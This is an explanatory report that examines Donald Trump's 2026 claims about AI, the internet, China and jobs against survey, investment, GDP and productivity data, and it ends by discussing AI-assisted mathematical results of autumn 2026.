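# Trump's February 2026 claims about AI, the internet, China and jobs

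## What Trump said about AI in the interview, and how he has repeated it

On 4 February 2026 President Donald Trump gave an interview at the White House to Tom Llamas, the evening news anchor at the American network NBC. They talked mostly about immigration, the economy and elections, but spent a few minutes on artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do work people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing an essay or a computer program. Trump said that AI may turn out to be bigger than the internet, that the United States leads China in it "by a lot", and that it is not killing jobs but will create a great many. He had made parts of this argument before, and he repeated it, in stronger and weaker forms, through the rest of 2026.

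Since taking office, Trump had issued directives to speed up AI development and had reversed precautions that his predecessor, Joe Biden, put in place, according to Keystone-SDA's *Trump* (2026), a Swiss agency report on the interview. Some American companies, including Amazon, had cited AI when they cut thousands of jobs, and Llamas mentioned Amazon in the interview.

NBC released an extended version of the interview on the evening of 4 February and kept further excerpts for the programme before the Super Bowl on Sunday 8 February, according to Axios' *From immigration to AI, 5 takeaways from Trump's NBC interview*. The exchange about AI is in the 4 February version. NBC also issued a transcript, and Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026) has the whole exchange, with small corrections to match the video. The White House's *President Trump Showcases Historic Successes, Future Vision in Exclusive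 NBC Interview* promoted the interview as a nearly hour-long Oval Office exclusive.

### Models, compute and data centres

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the model. During training, the model makes predictions about vast amounts of text or other data, and an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. ChatGPT, run by OpenAI, and Claude, run by its rival Anthropic, are chat services that give the public access to such models.

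A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Last year's frontier model may be unremarkable today, so any claim that one country leads another at the frontier needs a date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own computers, in any country. Once someone has downloaded it, the developer cannot take it back. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models on machines they control and sell access to the models. A country that is behind at the frontier can still supply much of the AI the world uses by releasing open-weight models.

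Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI. It requires specialised chips, in very large numbers for the biggest models, and electricity to run and cool them. The chips sit in data centres, which are buildings full of computers. Trump never used the term "data centre" in the exchange with Llamas. He spoke of "factories", buildings and "major plants". Most of the time he seems to have meant data centres, though he lumped them together with car plants and with the power stations he wants AI companies to build next door.

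### The exchange with Llamas

Llamas opened by asking whether Trump had ever used ChatGPT or Claude. "I haven't really, but I know all about it," Trump answered. He said AI "is going to be maybe the biggest thing, bigger than the internet", and bigger than anything else. He also said the United States was leading China and everybody else by a lot.

He then said that AI companies were all building in the United States and needed "twice the electric as we currently produce for the whole country", which he called crazy, since nobody could supply that much. He took credit for the solution, which was for each new building to have its own power plant. He then moved on to cars, saying that a Ford factory in Michigan had been due to close before his election and now ran three shifts a day.

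Llamas then said that some chief executives of AI companies were asking for guardrails, and asked whether Trump would be responsible if AI harmed humanity during his presidency. "Everything's on me as president," Trump said, but he did not address the guardrails. He predicted that AI would be the greatest producer of jobs, as well as the greatest "military producer" and "medical producer". He expected "tremendous good" and "probably some bad too".

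Llamas and Trump then argued about jobs, often talking over each other. Llamas said that AI was killing a lot of jobs. Trump replied, "No no, it's not killing," and said it was "going to create a lot of jobs". Llamas returned to current job losses and named Amazon. Trump said that "it hasn't really started" and that the major plants "haven't even been built". When Llamas pressed again, Trump said that more people were working in the United States than at any time in its 250 years, and that this "kills that question". Axios reported that NBC's fact-checkers found the statement correct but added that job growth had slowed sharply. Llamas then raised manufacturing jobs. Trump answered that people had said the same about the internet and robots. He said that everything was always going to kill jobs, "and you end up, if you're smart, doing great".

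### What he claimed and what he predicted

Data can confirm or refute Trump's claims that the United States was ahead of China in February 2026, that a record number of people were in work, and that AI was not killing jobs. The electricity figure probably belongs with these, although Trump left it unclear whether he meant what AI companies draw now or what they would draw if they built everything they plan. His other claims, such as that AI will be the biggest thing of all or the greatest source of jobs, are forecasts. Nobody could check them in February, and evidence can only make them more or less likely.

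Trump hedged his forecasts. He said that AI is "maybe" the biggest thing, that there will "probably" be some bad, and that people do well out of new machines "if you're smart", which leaves open that some people will not. He did not hedge his claims about the present. He also did not tell Llamas whether "by a lot" meant better models, more chips, more money or more customers.

Within about a minute, Trump argued both from the number of people in work today and from the claim that AI "hasn't really started". The second argument weakens the first, because if AI has hardly started, current employment is weak evidence of its effect on jobs, whether employment is high or low. "It hasn't really started" could also mean either that the job losses have not really started or that the hiring has not. Trump went straight on to the plants that companies had yet to build, which favours the second reading,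 but Llamas interrupted again and Trump never clarified what he meant.

Keystone-SDA left out most of this. It reported that Trump had predicted AI would become a more important innovation than the internet, without the "maybe", and that he had denied it would lead to job losses. The second claim, a common summary of his remarks, goes further than what he said. Economists distinguish displacement from net employment. Displacement is the loss of particular jobs or tasks to a machine, whatever happens to total employment. Net employment is the number of people in work after counting all the jobs lost and gained. Suppose a bank lets five hundred clerks go in the same year that builders of data centres hire eight hundred electricians. Displacement has occurred, but net employment has risen. Nearly everything Trump told Llamas was about the total: the greatest jobs producer, a lot of jobs, a record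 number at work. His remark about the internet and robots was also about how people "end up" and did not address who loses a job in the meantime.

One could still fairly read the broken-off "it's not killing" as a denial that AI was displacing anyone in February 2026, a claim that can be checked against the data. Trump does not say in the transcript that AI will never displace anyone.

The White House's list of highlights from the interview has one entry on AI. It includes the "maybe" and the lead over China, but omits the entire argument about jobs and the words "some bad".

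### From "the new internet" to the industrial revolution

Trump had made similar claims before his interview with Llamas. At an event in Washington in July 2025, he called AI one of the most important technological revolutions in the history of the world, according to Vetogate's *ترامب* (2026), an Egyptian news report. In an interview with Norah O'Donnell on 31 October 2025, which CBS's *60 Minutes* broadcast two days later, he called AI "the new internet" and "the new everything all put together", according to Rev's *The Donald Trump 2025 60 Minutes Interview* (2025).

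That put AI roughly level with the internet, or with the internet and everything else combined. In February he said that it would "maybe" be bigger, and by the summer he had dropped both the "maybe" and the future tense. On 18 June he told Marc Caputo of Axios that AI was "bigger than the internet" and that he had seen nothing to match it among the "different things" that had come along in his time, according to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026). He told the business channel CNBC that it was "much bigger than the Internet" and said that he was going by numbers. PolitiQuote's *Donald Trump* (2026), an automatic index of politicians' video statements, dates that remark to 3 July. On 29 July he told reporters that AI was "bigger than anything ever was", according to IANS's *AI bigger than internet, US must maintain lead over China, says Trump* (2026). He claimed the largest margin in a summer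 interview with the political outlet Punchbowl News, saying that AI was "bigger than the internet by many times", as The Next Web's *‘Data centres could be bigger than oil’* reports.

Trump had not really raised AI's rank, because he had already told Llamas it might be bigger than anything else, but he had become more certain and claimed a larger gap. His wording did not get steadily stronger, though. Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’* (2026) reports that in mid-September he returned to a forecast, posting that AI "will be bigger" than the internet and that warnings of doomsday were a hoax. On 21 September, Bolt (2026) reported the same prediction for Townhall, a conservative site, in *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet*.

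Comparing AI to the industrial revolution, the move from hand work to machines and factories that began in the eighteenth century, is a much bigger claim than comparing it to the internet. Trump's own economists had raised the comparison in April 2026 in a chapter of their annual report, The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They called AI "potentially transformative", noted that people often compare its effects with those of the industrial revolution, and described how that revolution let the industrialising countries pull ahead of the rest of the world.

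On 17 November, Trump told a summit of South-East Asian countries in the Philippines that the United States and its partners were developing superintelligence, which he called the greatest opportunity for economic growth since the industrial revolution. Vetogate and RIA Novosti's *Трамп назвал искусственный интеллект главной возможностью роста экономики* (2026) both reported the comparison. In the same speech, he called for caution with the technology and said that problems people had worked on for forty years now took five minutes to solve.

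Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond the best human minds, but Trump may simply mean AI when he uses the word after 29 September. On that date he signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in government language, and The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order as the start of an era of "Super Intelligence".

Three days after the summit, Trump made a larger claim. At a White House news conference on 20 November, he said that AI was bigger than the industrial revolution, that people were saying so, believe it or not, and that he agreed. The source is a Russian-language report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, *Трамп назвал развитие ИИ в США масштабнее промышленной революции* (2026), so his English words may have been a little different. *10 Top Takeaways From Trump's Wild, Wide-Ranging Friday News Conference*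 (Rosenberg, 2026), an American account of the same event, covers his remarks on data centres but omits this one. The remark is consistent with what he had said that week, but its exact wording deserves less weight than remarks preserved on video in English.

### China, and what the lead consists of

Trump's wording on China has barely changed. He told O'Donnell in October 2025 that the United States was leading the AI race "by a lot", and he repeated the phrase to Llamas in February, Caputo in June and reporters in July. His mildest version came on 4 May 2026, at a small-business event at the White House, where he said only "We're leading China in AI" and described a "very friendly competition" with President Xi Jinping, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump says AI will probably kill jobs* (2026). The administration has since adopted the claim, using its new term "super intelligence",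 or "SI". The White House's *Lead the World in SI* credits Trump with making the country the world leader in super intelligence and cites more than $2.7 trillion of investment in technology and "SI".

The *60 Minutes* interview gives the best idea of what he means by a lead. "We're winning it because we're producing electricity like never before," he told O'Donnell, and he explained that companies were building generating plants alongside their data centres and selling the surplus to the grid. Talking to Caputo in June, he again went from the lead to the power plants and back. This suggests he is thinking mainly of how fast American companies can build and power data centres, which is a claim about compute. That claim could be true or false regardless of how far Chinese models are behind American ones.

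He has also suggested that the country could lose its lead. O'Donnell asked whether China would win if it could buy the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips. Trump said not necessarily, but that the Chinese "would certainly have an equal advantage". By that account, one decision on chip exports could erase a lead he had described as "by a lot". In July he worried aloud that too many restrictions on American companies might leave the country "second to China".

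Trump has repeated the electricity figure alongside the claim about China, but he has changed what it refers to. In February and again in June, he said the AI industry as a whole needed twice the electricity the country produces. In the Punchbowl interview, he said a data centre could need more electricity than the entire nation uses, sometimes twice as much. The Next Web objected that no single site comes close to using that much.

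Trump has also added a threat to his assurance that everyone was building in the United States. At the November news conference, Rosenberg reported, he threatened "a tremendous tax" on companies that build data centres in other countries. He had just returned from meeting Xi and said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, according to CBS News' *Watch Live* (2026).

### Jobs

Trump's position has changed most on jobs. At the small-business event on 4 May, he recalled someone asking whether AI would take people's jobs. He said he had replied, "Well, you're probably right, maybe a little bit ..." He explicitly accepted some displacement, hedged with "probably" and "maybe", but promised new jobs without qualification, as he did in February.

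Sixteen days later Trump repeated his February answer. A reporter at Joint Base Andrews, the airfield that presidents use outside Washington, asked what he would tell families who feared that their children would find no work. Trump said AI had been amazing because there were "more people working right now" than ever before. *Try to Make Any Sense of This Trump Answer* (2026), a hostile article in The New Republic, reported the exchange, called his statement untrue and cited unemployment rates against it. Those rates don't disprove his claim, because they measure a share of the workforce and Trump was talking about the number of people working. His answer was weak because the reporter had asked about the future. In June he told Caputo, in general terms, that the good "far outweighs the bad" and that the government would find the bad and stop it.

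Trump then said in an interview with Bev Turner of the British channel GB News that AI would create "millions of jobs because it's going to create business", according to Tech Times UK's *Trump Says AI Will Create 'Millions and Millions' of Jobs* (2026), published on 4 September. He added that "so far I'm right because it's creating millions and millions of jobs". He specified that these were construction jobs, and he allowed for "some negatives" that he said would sort themselves out.

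In February, Trump was predicting future hiring, because nobody had built the plants yet. By September he said the hiring was under way and in the millions, a claim that can be checked against employment figures. He had also narrowed the claim to jobs building data centres, and a site needs far fewer construction workers once the building is finished.

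## AI and the internet compared so far: users, investment and output

Trump told CNBC in July 2026 that he was going by numbers when he called AI "much bigger than the Internet". Which numbers are relevant depends on what "bigger" means. It could mean that AI has a larger effect than the internet today, or that AI has a larger effect now, about four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT, than the internet had about four years after it opened to business. It could also mean that AI will eventually have the larger effect, as Trump forecast to Llamas in February. Existing data can inform the first two comparisons, but the third depends on forecasts.

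Comparing AI and the internet at the same age requires a start date for each. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, date the internet from April 1995, when the US National Science Foundation retired its research network and let the internet carry commercial traffic. They date generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By those dates, AI turned four in November 2026, an age the internet reached in spring 1999. Both dates are debatable, since people were browsing the web before 1995 and OpenAI was selling access to text-writing models before ChatGPT. The economists chose the dates partly by asking ChatGPT, according to a footnote. Moving either date by a year would change little of what follows.

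### Users

Bick and colleagues use a national online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. It asks about generative AI in nearly the same words as a long-running government survey, which began asking about computer use at work in 1984 and internet use anywhere in 2001. This makes the answers about as comparable as answers from different decades can be. For internet use before 2001, the economists rely on estimates for people of all ages from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency.

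Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 39.6% of their respondents used generative AI in late 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. The internet had reached about 20% of Americans at the same age, and the personal computer took three years to reach 20%. The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) raised the late-2024 figure to 45%. The share was 54.6% a year later, according to *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025), and 60.8% in August 2026, the latest wave on Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

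The 2024 paper puts internet use at 20% in year two and 60% in year seven. It gives no figure for year four, but a straight line between those points passes through 36%. AI reached the internet's year-seven level in less than four years, so by this estimate it is about 25 percentage points ahead of the internet at the same age.

Other surveys give broadly similar figures. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of Americans were using generative AI in May 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* gives a lower figure of 49% of adults in February 2026. However, Pew asked only about chatbots and included people over 64, of whom 23% used them. Among adults under 50, the share was 63%.

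AI's fast adoption is weaker evidence of its importance than it seems. In 1997, a household needed a computer, a modem and a monthly contract with an internet provider to get online, while trying ChatGPT in 2023 took only a web browser. AI spread quickly in large part because the internet had already put a connected device in nearly every home. Bick and colleagues cite the lower cost of getting started as a likely reason for AI's faster early adoption, and warn that equal adoption of two technologies need not mean equal benefit.

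AI still has far fewer users than the internet. It can hardly have more, because nearly everyone who uses a chatbot reaches it online. In 2022, 96.8% of Americans aged 18 to 64 lived in a household with internet access.

A count of users also gives the same weight to someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe last month as to a programmer who works with one all day. In August 2026, 40.5% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, but they used it during only 5.3% of all working hours. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) calls adoption at work "widespread but shallow" because people use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of these, fewer than half of workers use it. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that recent surveys disagree about whether use at work is growing. One team reports a fall, while Gallup and Bick's team report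 continued growth.

Regular use is rising fast, however. The share of American adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August, according to polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, which Edelman reports in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*. Nobody has a comparable series for the internet in 1999. The government's early questions about internet use did not separate work from leisure or count hours.

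### Investment

Companies are spending more on AI, as a share of gross domestic product (GDP), than telecom companies spent on the internet when that spending peaked. GDP is the value of everything a country produces in a year.

The internet's big building boom came in the second half of the 1990s, when telecom companies laid fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. Listed American telecom companies increased their capital spending, which covers lasting assets such as cables and equipment, from $47 billion in 1995 (about 0.6% of GDP) to a peak of $121 billion in 2000 (about 1.2%).

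The AI boom has already surpassed the telecom buildout, according to Jason Furman, an economist who advised President Barack Obama. Furman's *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) puts current spending on data centres, and on the computers and communications equipment in them, at about 2.5% of GDP, or roughly $840 billion a year. In 2025 the major AI companies, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI, committed roughly $300 billion to capital investment, according to the New York Fed (2026), a regional branch of the US central bank. That is around 1% of GDP.

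The 2.5% includes computers and network equipment that companies would have bought anyway. To isolate the boom, Furman subtracts the 2015 to 2022 trend, which leaves 1.3% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI uses a similar method, adding above-trend spending on computers to spending on data centre construction and networking. The fairest telecom comparison is the increase over 1995, about 0.6% of GDP. On either basis, the AI boom is about twice as large as the telecom boom.

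The gap would shrink under a broader definition of the internet boom. The telecom figures leave out the servers, office computers and software that banks, shops and manufacturers bought in the 1990s, partly to get online. There is no clear way to separate the internet-related purchases from the rest. AI has probably attracted more investment than the internet had at the same age, but less than twice as much.

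Forecasters expect the spending to keep growing. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) presents research by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who finds that the boom could require 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. Furman cites the same work for the view that the boom will become larger than even the building of the railroads. In an earlier draft, *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh observed that people often describe AI as intangible, although its economic footprint so far is "strikingly physical".

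Investment is a poor guide to a technology's eventual worth because it shows what companies expect, and they can be wrong in either direction. When the telecom sector crashed in 2002, only 2.7% of fibre-optic lines were in use. An essay in Fortune (2026) compares today's AI spending with that boom and with the American railroad boom that ended in the crash of 1873, which "did not end well." The internet did very well after 2002, although many of the companies that built it did not.

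### What the building has added to GDP

Spending on data centres and equipment amounts to 2.5% of GDP. Furman estimates that it has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, rather than the couple of per cent one might expect.

Most of the difference comes from imports, because GDP counts only what a country produces. When an American company buys $100 million of servers from Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million to investment and subtract $100 million for imports, so the purchase adds nothing to American GDP. Furman assumes that companies import 75% of the extra equipment and buildings: close to 90% of the computers, 80% of the communications equipment, and about 10% of the construction. The extra spending equals 1.3% of GDP, and about one percentage point of that goes abroad.

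He then ran the remainder through FRB/US, a model of the American economy that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, has used since 1996. He compared a simulated economy with the data centre boom to one without it. By the third quarter of 2026, GDP was about 0.3% higher and the unemployment rate about 0.1 percentage point lower in the economy with the boom.

Rising share prices add about as much again, because shareholders who feel richer spend more. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT's release. Including this extra spending, GDP is about 0.6% higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage point lower. The GDP figure is the total increase in the economy's size, not an increase in its annual growth rate. Currently, 0.6% of GDP is around $200 billion a year.

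Growth figures can make the effect of AI investment look larger. Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, for The Fiscal Times, that the economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, its fastest in a year, and that investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%. But in the same quarter, imports of chips and other AI goods pulled growth down, and investment in housing fell at a rate of 3.3%. Furman's model includes part of that trade-off. The economy was already near full employment, so extra demand from data centres pushes up interest rates, which discourages people from building homes. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has also fallen, from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%.

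Furman stresses that this is one model and "not the definitive truth". His estimate covers only the effect of building AI and of the stock boom around it. It leaves out whatever workers and companies gain by using AI, which should matter far more in the long run. Economists look at productivity to measure those gains.

### Output per hour

Labour productivity is output per hour of work. If ten bakers make 100 loaves an hour and later make 110, their labour productivity has risen by 10%. Over decades, productivity growth largely determines how fast a country's standard of living can rise.

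American productivity grew by 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and by 1.6% a year after that, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank that studies technology policy. Within that first period, growth slowed to about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, rose to about 2.8% between roughly 1995 and 2004, and then fell again.

Many economists attribute most of the revival to information technology. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, then economists at the Federal Reserve, made one of the best-known estimates in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). They used growth accounting, which divides growth in output per hour among more equipment per worker, better-qualified workers, and a remainder that reflects better ways of doing things. They found that annual productivity growth rose by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the 1990s, and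 that information technology accounted for about two-thirds of the rise. Part of that contribution came from companies' use of computers, and part from rapid efficiency gains among the makers of computers and chips.

An extra two-thirds of a percentage point a year from 1996 to 1999 meant that, by the end of those four years, the economy produced roughly 2.7% more per hour than it otherwise would have. That figure covers all information technology, so the internet's own share must be smaller. Smith (2026), in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, says the internet was "surely part of that story", because it helped companies reorganise their supply chains and find customers, suppliers and workers more easily.

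In the newest figures for the AI era, US productivity grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*. Growth in the third quarter alone was faster, at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but single quarters vary widely and a full year is a better guide. Earlier in the year, the Bureau had revised average growth over the current business cycle, which began at the end of 2019, from 2.0% to 2.2%.

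So productivity is growing faster than it did in the 2010s but more slowly than it did during the internet boom, and it is doubtful that AI deserves much credit for the improvement. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a review by Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far and that the recent pickup mostly predates generative AI. *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, adjusts the figures for how hard companies are working their existing staff and machines. This makes the apparent technology boom disappear, and CSIS concludes that the current data look "nothing like" those of the internet buildout. Furman is slightly more hopeful. He believes that AI has begun to raise productivity a little, but says the effect is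 hard to see.

Surveys of users provide a rough check. In 2024, Bick and colleagues asked people how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. The answers came to 1.4% of all working hours, which the economists converted to a potential productivity gain of 1.1%. By August 2026, the time saved had reached 2.1%. If the same conversion still holds, the potential gain is now around 1.6%, built up over nearly four years. This is an upper range for this method rather than a measurement, because people may misjudge the time they save, and an hour saved raises output only if the worker uses it productively. Even at face value, it is below the 2.7% for information technology in the late 1990s.

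The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI. American companies had been buying computers for decades by 1995, and the late-1990s productivity gains came partly from those earlier purchases. The United States also made more of its own computer equipment then, so improvements at its factories counted directly towards American productivity. Much of the equivalent progress now happens in Taiwan.

### Why early productivity figures can mislead

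In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The remark became known as the Solow paradox. IBM had launched its personal computer six years earlier, and offices across the country had bought one, yet productivity growth remained poor. It picked up in 1995.

Electricity had followed a similar course. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, described how manufacturers had laid out their factories around a central steam engine, which drove the machines through belts. Electric motors made a different kind of factory possible, but owners gained little if they only replaced the steam engine with an electric one. They had to redesign the building and the work to benefit.

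A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. Computers, electricity and AI are all candidates, and Carollo and colleagues think AI appears to meet all three conditions. The benefits of such a technology tend to come late because many other things have to change first.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added an argument about measurement, which they call the productivity J-curve. Suppose an insurer has 100 clerks who each process ten claims a day, or 1,000 in total. For a year, it takes ten clerks off claims to clean up old records, design a new process around AI and retrain their colleagues. The same staff now process 900 claims a day, so measured productivity falls by 10%. The ten clerks' work is valuable, but it isn't sold, so it is largely left out of the statistics. The next year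 they return to claims, and under the new process every clerk handles twelve a day, or 1,200 in total. Measured productivity rises by a third, although the real improvement on the old process is 20%. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

If much of the American economy is now like the insurer in its first year, official figures understate what AI is doing. Brynjolfsson, who teaches at Stanford, thinks the dip is over. In February 2026 he argued that productivity growth had roughly doubled in 2025 and that the country was entering the curve's "harvest phase" (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The data since then have not supported him very well. Productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, slightly below the average for 1947 to 2007, and a Federal Reserve (2026) note in July found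 only limited signs of a broad transformation in output and employment.

The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI, but it is weak evidence that AI will have a large payoff. Technologies with large delayed payoffs and those with small payoffs can produce the same disappointing figures in year four. The theory does not favour AI over the internet either, because companies in the late 1990s were also reorganising in ways that the statistics missed.

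AI could be compared with the personal computer as well as the internet. In 1985, four years after IBM released its personal computer, productivity growth was still sluggish, while in 1999, four years after the internet opened to commercial use, a boom was under way. AI has reached people at least as fast as the internet did, through equipment they already owned. But if companies have to redesign their work before they see much benefit, AI may take as long to affect output as the computer did.

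### Value that GDP misses

GDP counts what people pay for, and people pay nothing for most web searches and many chatbot conversations. GDP includes some of their value through advertising, but a free service that saves someone an hour outside work barely adds to it.

Brynjolfsson and the economist Avinash Collis measure this hidden value by asking people whether they would keep a service or give it up for a set period in return for a sum of money, which varies from person to person. If half of users would give up a service for a month for $40, its value to the median user is $40. Survey answers may not match what people would actually do, so in some of the experiments the researchers picked a few participants at random, paid them, and held them to their choice.

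*Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being* (2019), co-written by Felix Eggers, gives the main results for the internet. In 2017 the median user wanted about $17,500 to give up all search engines for a year, about $8,400 to give up email and about $3,600 to give up online maps. Facebook was worth far less, at around $40 to $50 a month.

Collis and Brynjolfsson asked users of generative AI a similar question and reported the results in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (The Wall Street Journal, August 2025). The average user wanted $98 to give it up for a month, or nearly $1,200 for a year. Across about 82 million American users, that comes to $97 billion for 2024.

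By this measure AI was worth more to its users than Facebook and much less than search or email. The comparison may overstate AI's value, because the AI figure is an average, which a few devoted users can pull upwards, while the figures for internet services are medians. But the AI figure is also old for this field. Far more people use AI now, many of them almost daily, and the models are much better, so the value has very probably risen, though it would have to rise a long way to overtake search.

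The two columns also overlap somewhat. People who said in 2017 how much money they would accept to give up search engines had no chatbot to use instead, and many would presumably accept less today. Part of the value AI adds is therefore taken over from older internet services. Someone who gave up the internet would also lose nearly all access to AI.

Nobody ran such an experiment in 1999, so AI and the internet can't be compared at the same age. Smith cites later studies that found large gains to consumers from online shopping and to households from good internet access, but those studies cover a period when the internet had already been open to business for two decades or more.

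| Measure | Internet | AI | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users today | 96.8% of Americans aged 18–64 had access at home (2022) | 60.8% of the same age group used generative AI (August 2026) | Internet |
| Users at about four years | About 36% of Americans (interpolated) | 60.8% | AI |
| Investment, as a share of US GDP | Telecom companies: about 1.2% at the peak in 2000 | Data centres and equipment: about 2.5%, of which 1.3% is above the earlier trend (2026) | AI |
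| Gain in output per hour at about four years | Roughly 2.7% for all information technology; less for the internet alone | Small so far; perhaps 1.6% if workers used all the time saved productively | Probably the internet |
| Value to a user, per year | About $17,500 for search and $8,400 for email (median, 2017) | Nearly $1,200 (average, published in 2025) | Internet |

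## Whether AI will come to matter more than the internet

Four years of figures on users and spending cannot settle Trump's forecast that AI will be bigger than the internet. Judging it first requires deciding how to rank the two technologies, given that AI runs on the internet and may do great harm.

### What it would mean to matter more

Asking what the world would lose if a technology vanished tomorrow is useful for deciding which cables to guard, but not for judging Trump's forecast, because that test makes the forecast false whatever AI goes on to do. People reach nearly all AI through the internet, and developers trained today's models largely on text that other people had posted there. Losing the internet would therefore mean losing most AI too. By the same test, the internet can't matter more than electricity, and hardly anything matters more than farming.

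A better question is how much each technology adds to what people already had. Printing needed paper, but one can still reasonably say that it changed Europe more than paper did. By this measure, AI can matter more than the internet, though the credit is hard to divide because some of what AI adds comes from the people who wrote the web pages it was trained on. AI also depends on the internet less than it seems to, since an open-weight model can run offline once downloaded.

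A technology's importance depends on the size of its effects, whether they are good or bad. Nuclear weapons would rank high on most lists of important twentieth-century technologies but low on most lists of beneficial ones. If AI caused a catastrophe, Trump would have been right that it was bigger than the internet but badly wrong about the "tremendous good". So AI matters more than the internet if, over the same number of years, it makes a bigger difference to what people can do and produce, for better or worse.

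### General-purpose technologies and methods of invention

The usual definition of a general-purpose technology comes from Trajtenberg and Bresnahan's *General Purpose Technologies*. They wrote that such a technology prompts further inventions because each improvement in it makes research and development more productive in the industries that use it.

The internet easily fits the definition of a general purpose technology. Nearly every industry uses it, connections have become thousands of times faster, and shops, banks and film studios have built new products on it. But some economists would not count it separately. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General purpose technologies*, call electricity and information technology probably the two most important so far, and date the era of information technology from 1971. In that history, the internet is one stage of that era, and AI may turn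 out to be another.

A rarer kind of technology is the "invention of a method of invention". The economist Zvi Griliches used the phrase in 1957 for hybrid corn. Breeders could use the same crossing technique to develop a new variety for each region's soil and climate, so the technique was worth far more than any single variety. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation* (Cockburn, Henderson and Stern, 2018) applies the idea to AI and suggests that AI might have an even larger effect by changing how people invent things than by making the existing economy more efficient.

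The internet helped inventors a great deal by giving them quick access to papers, data and distant colleagues, but people still had to come up with the ideas. It was a general-purpose technology and, at most, a weak method of invention. When Cockburn and colleagues wrote, researchers also used AI mainly as a better tool, for finding patterns in data, but by late 2026 AI was making some discoveries itself.

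### The mathematics of autumn 2026

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis, proposed by Bernhard Riemann in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. It was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof also covers a broader version of the hypothesis, for a family of related functions.

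Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files, about 17 million lines in all, written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checking every file at the University of Waterloo without finding an error, and a second, independently written checker accepted everything the main theorems depend on. Five days after the announcement, a team at Anthropic and Claude posted a version of about 76,000 lines. People are still working out why the proof works. Rubinstein's guide for human readers had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still took thirteen intermediate claims on trust.

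Alpöge worked with Claude, so the result doesn't show that AI can make discoveries alone. A result from October comes closer to showing that. It concerns 3-SAT, a type of logic puzzle that can be pictured as a panel of switches and a list of conditions. Each condition mentions three switches, such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 4 is off, or switch 9 is on". The puzzle is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets every condition. With *n* switches there are 2<sup>*n*</sup> settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all.

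Cleverer methods existed, but computer scientists widely believed that none could avoid this kind of growth. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any method needs at least 2<sup>*cn*</sup> steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* above zero. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it. In the new method the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so no fixed *c* works. An internal Claude model found the core of the method on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with no human input. Staff then helped improve the presentation. OpenAI announced its own refutation, also by an AI model, on 26 October.

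These are major discoveries, but they may have little direct economic value. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the best version of OpenAI's method simply tries every setting for any puzzle with fewer than 2<sup>131071</sup> variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle with that many. The results are strong evidence of what AI can do, but much weaker evidence of what it will do for the economy.

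### The case that AI will matter more

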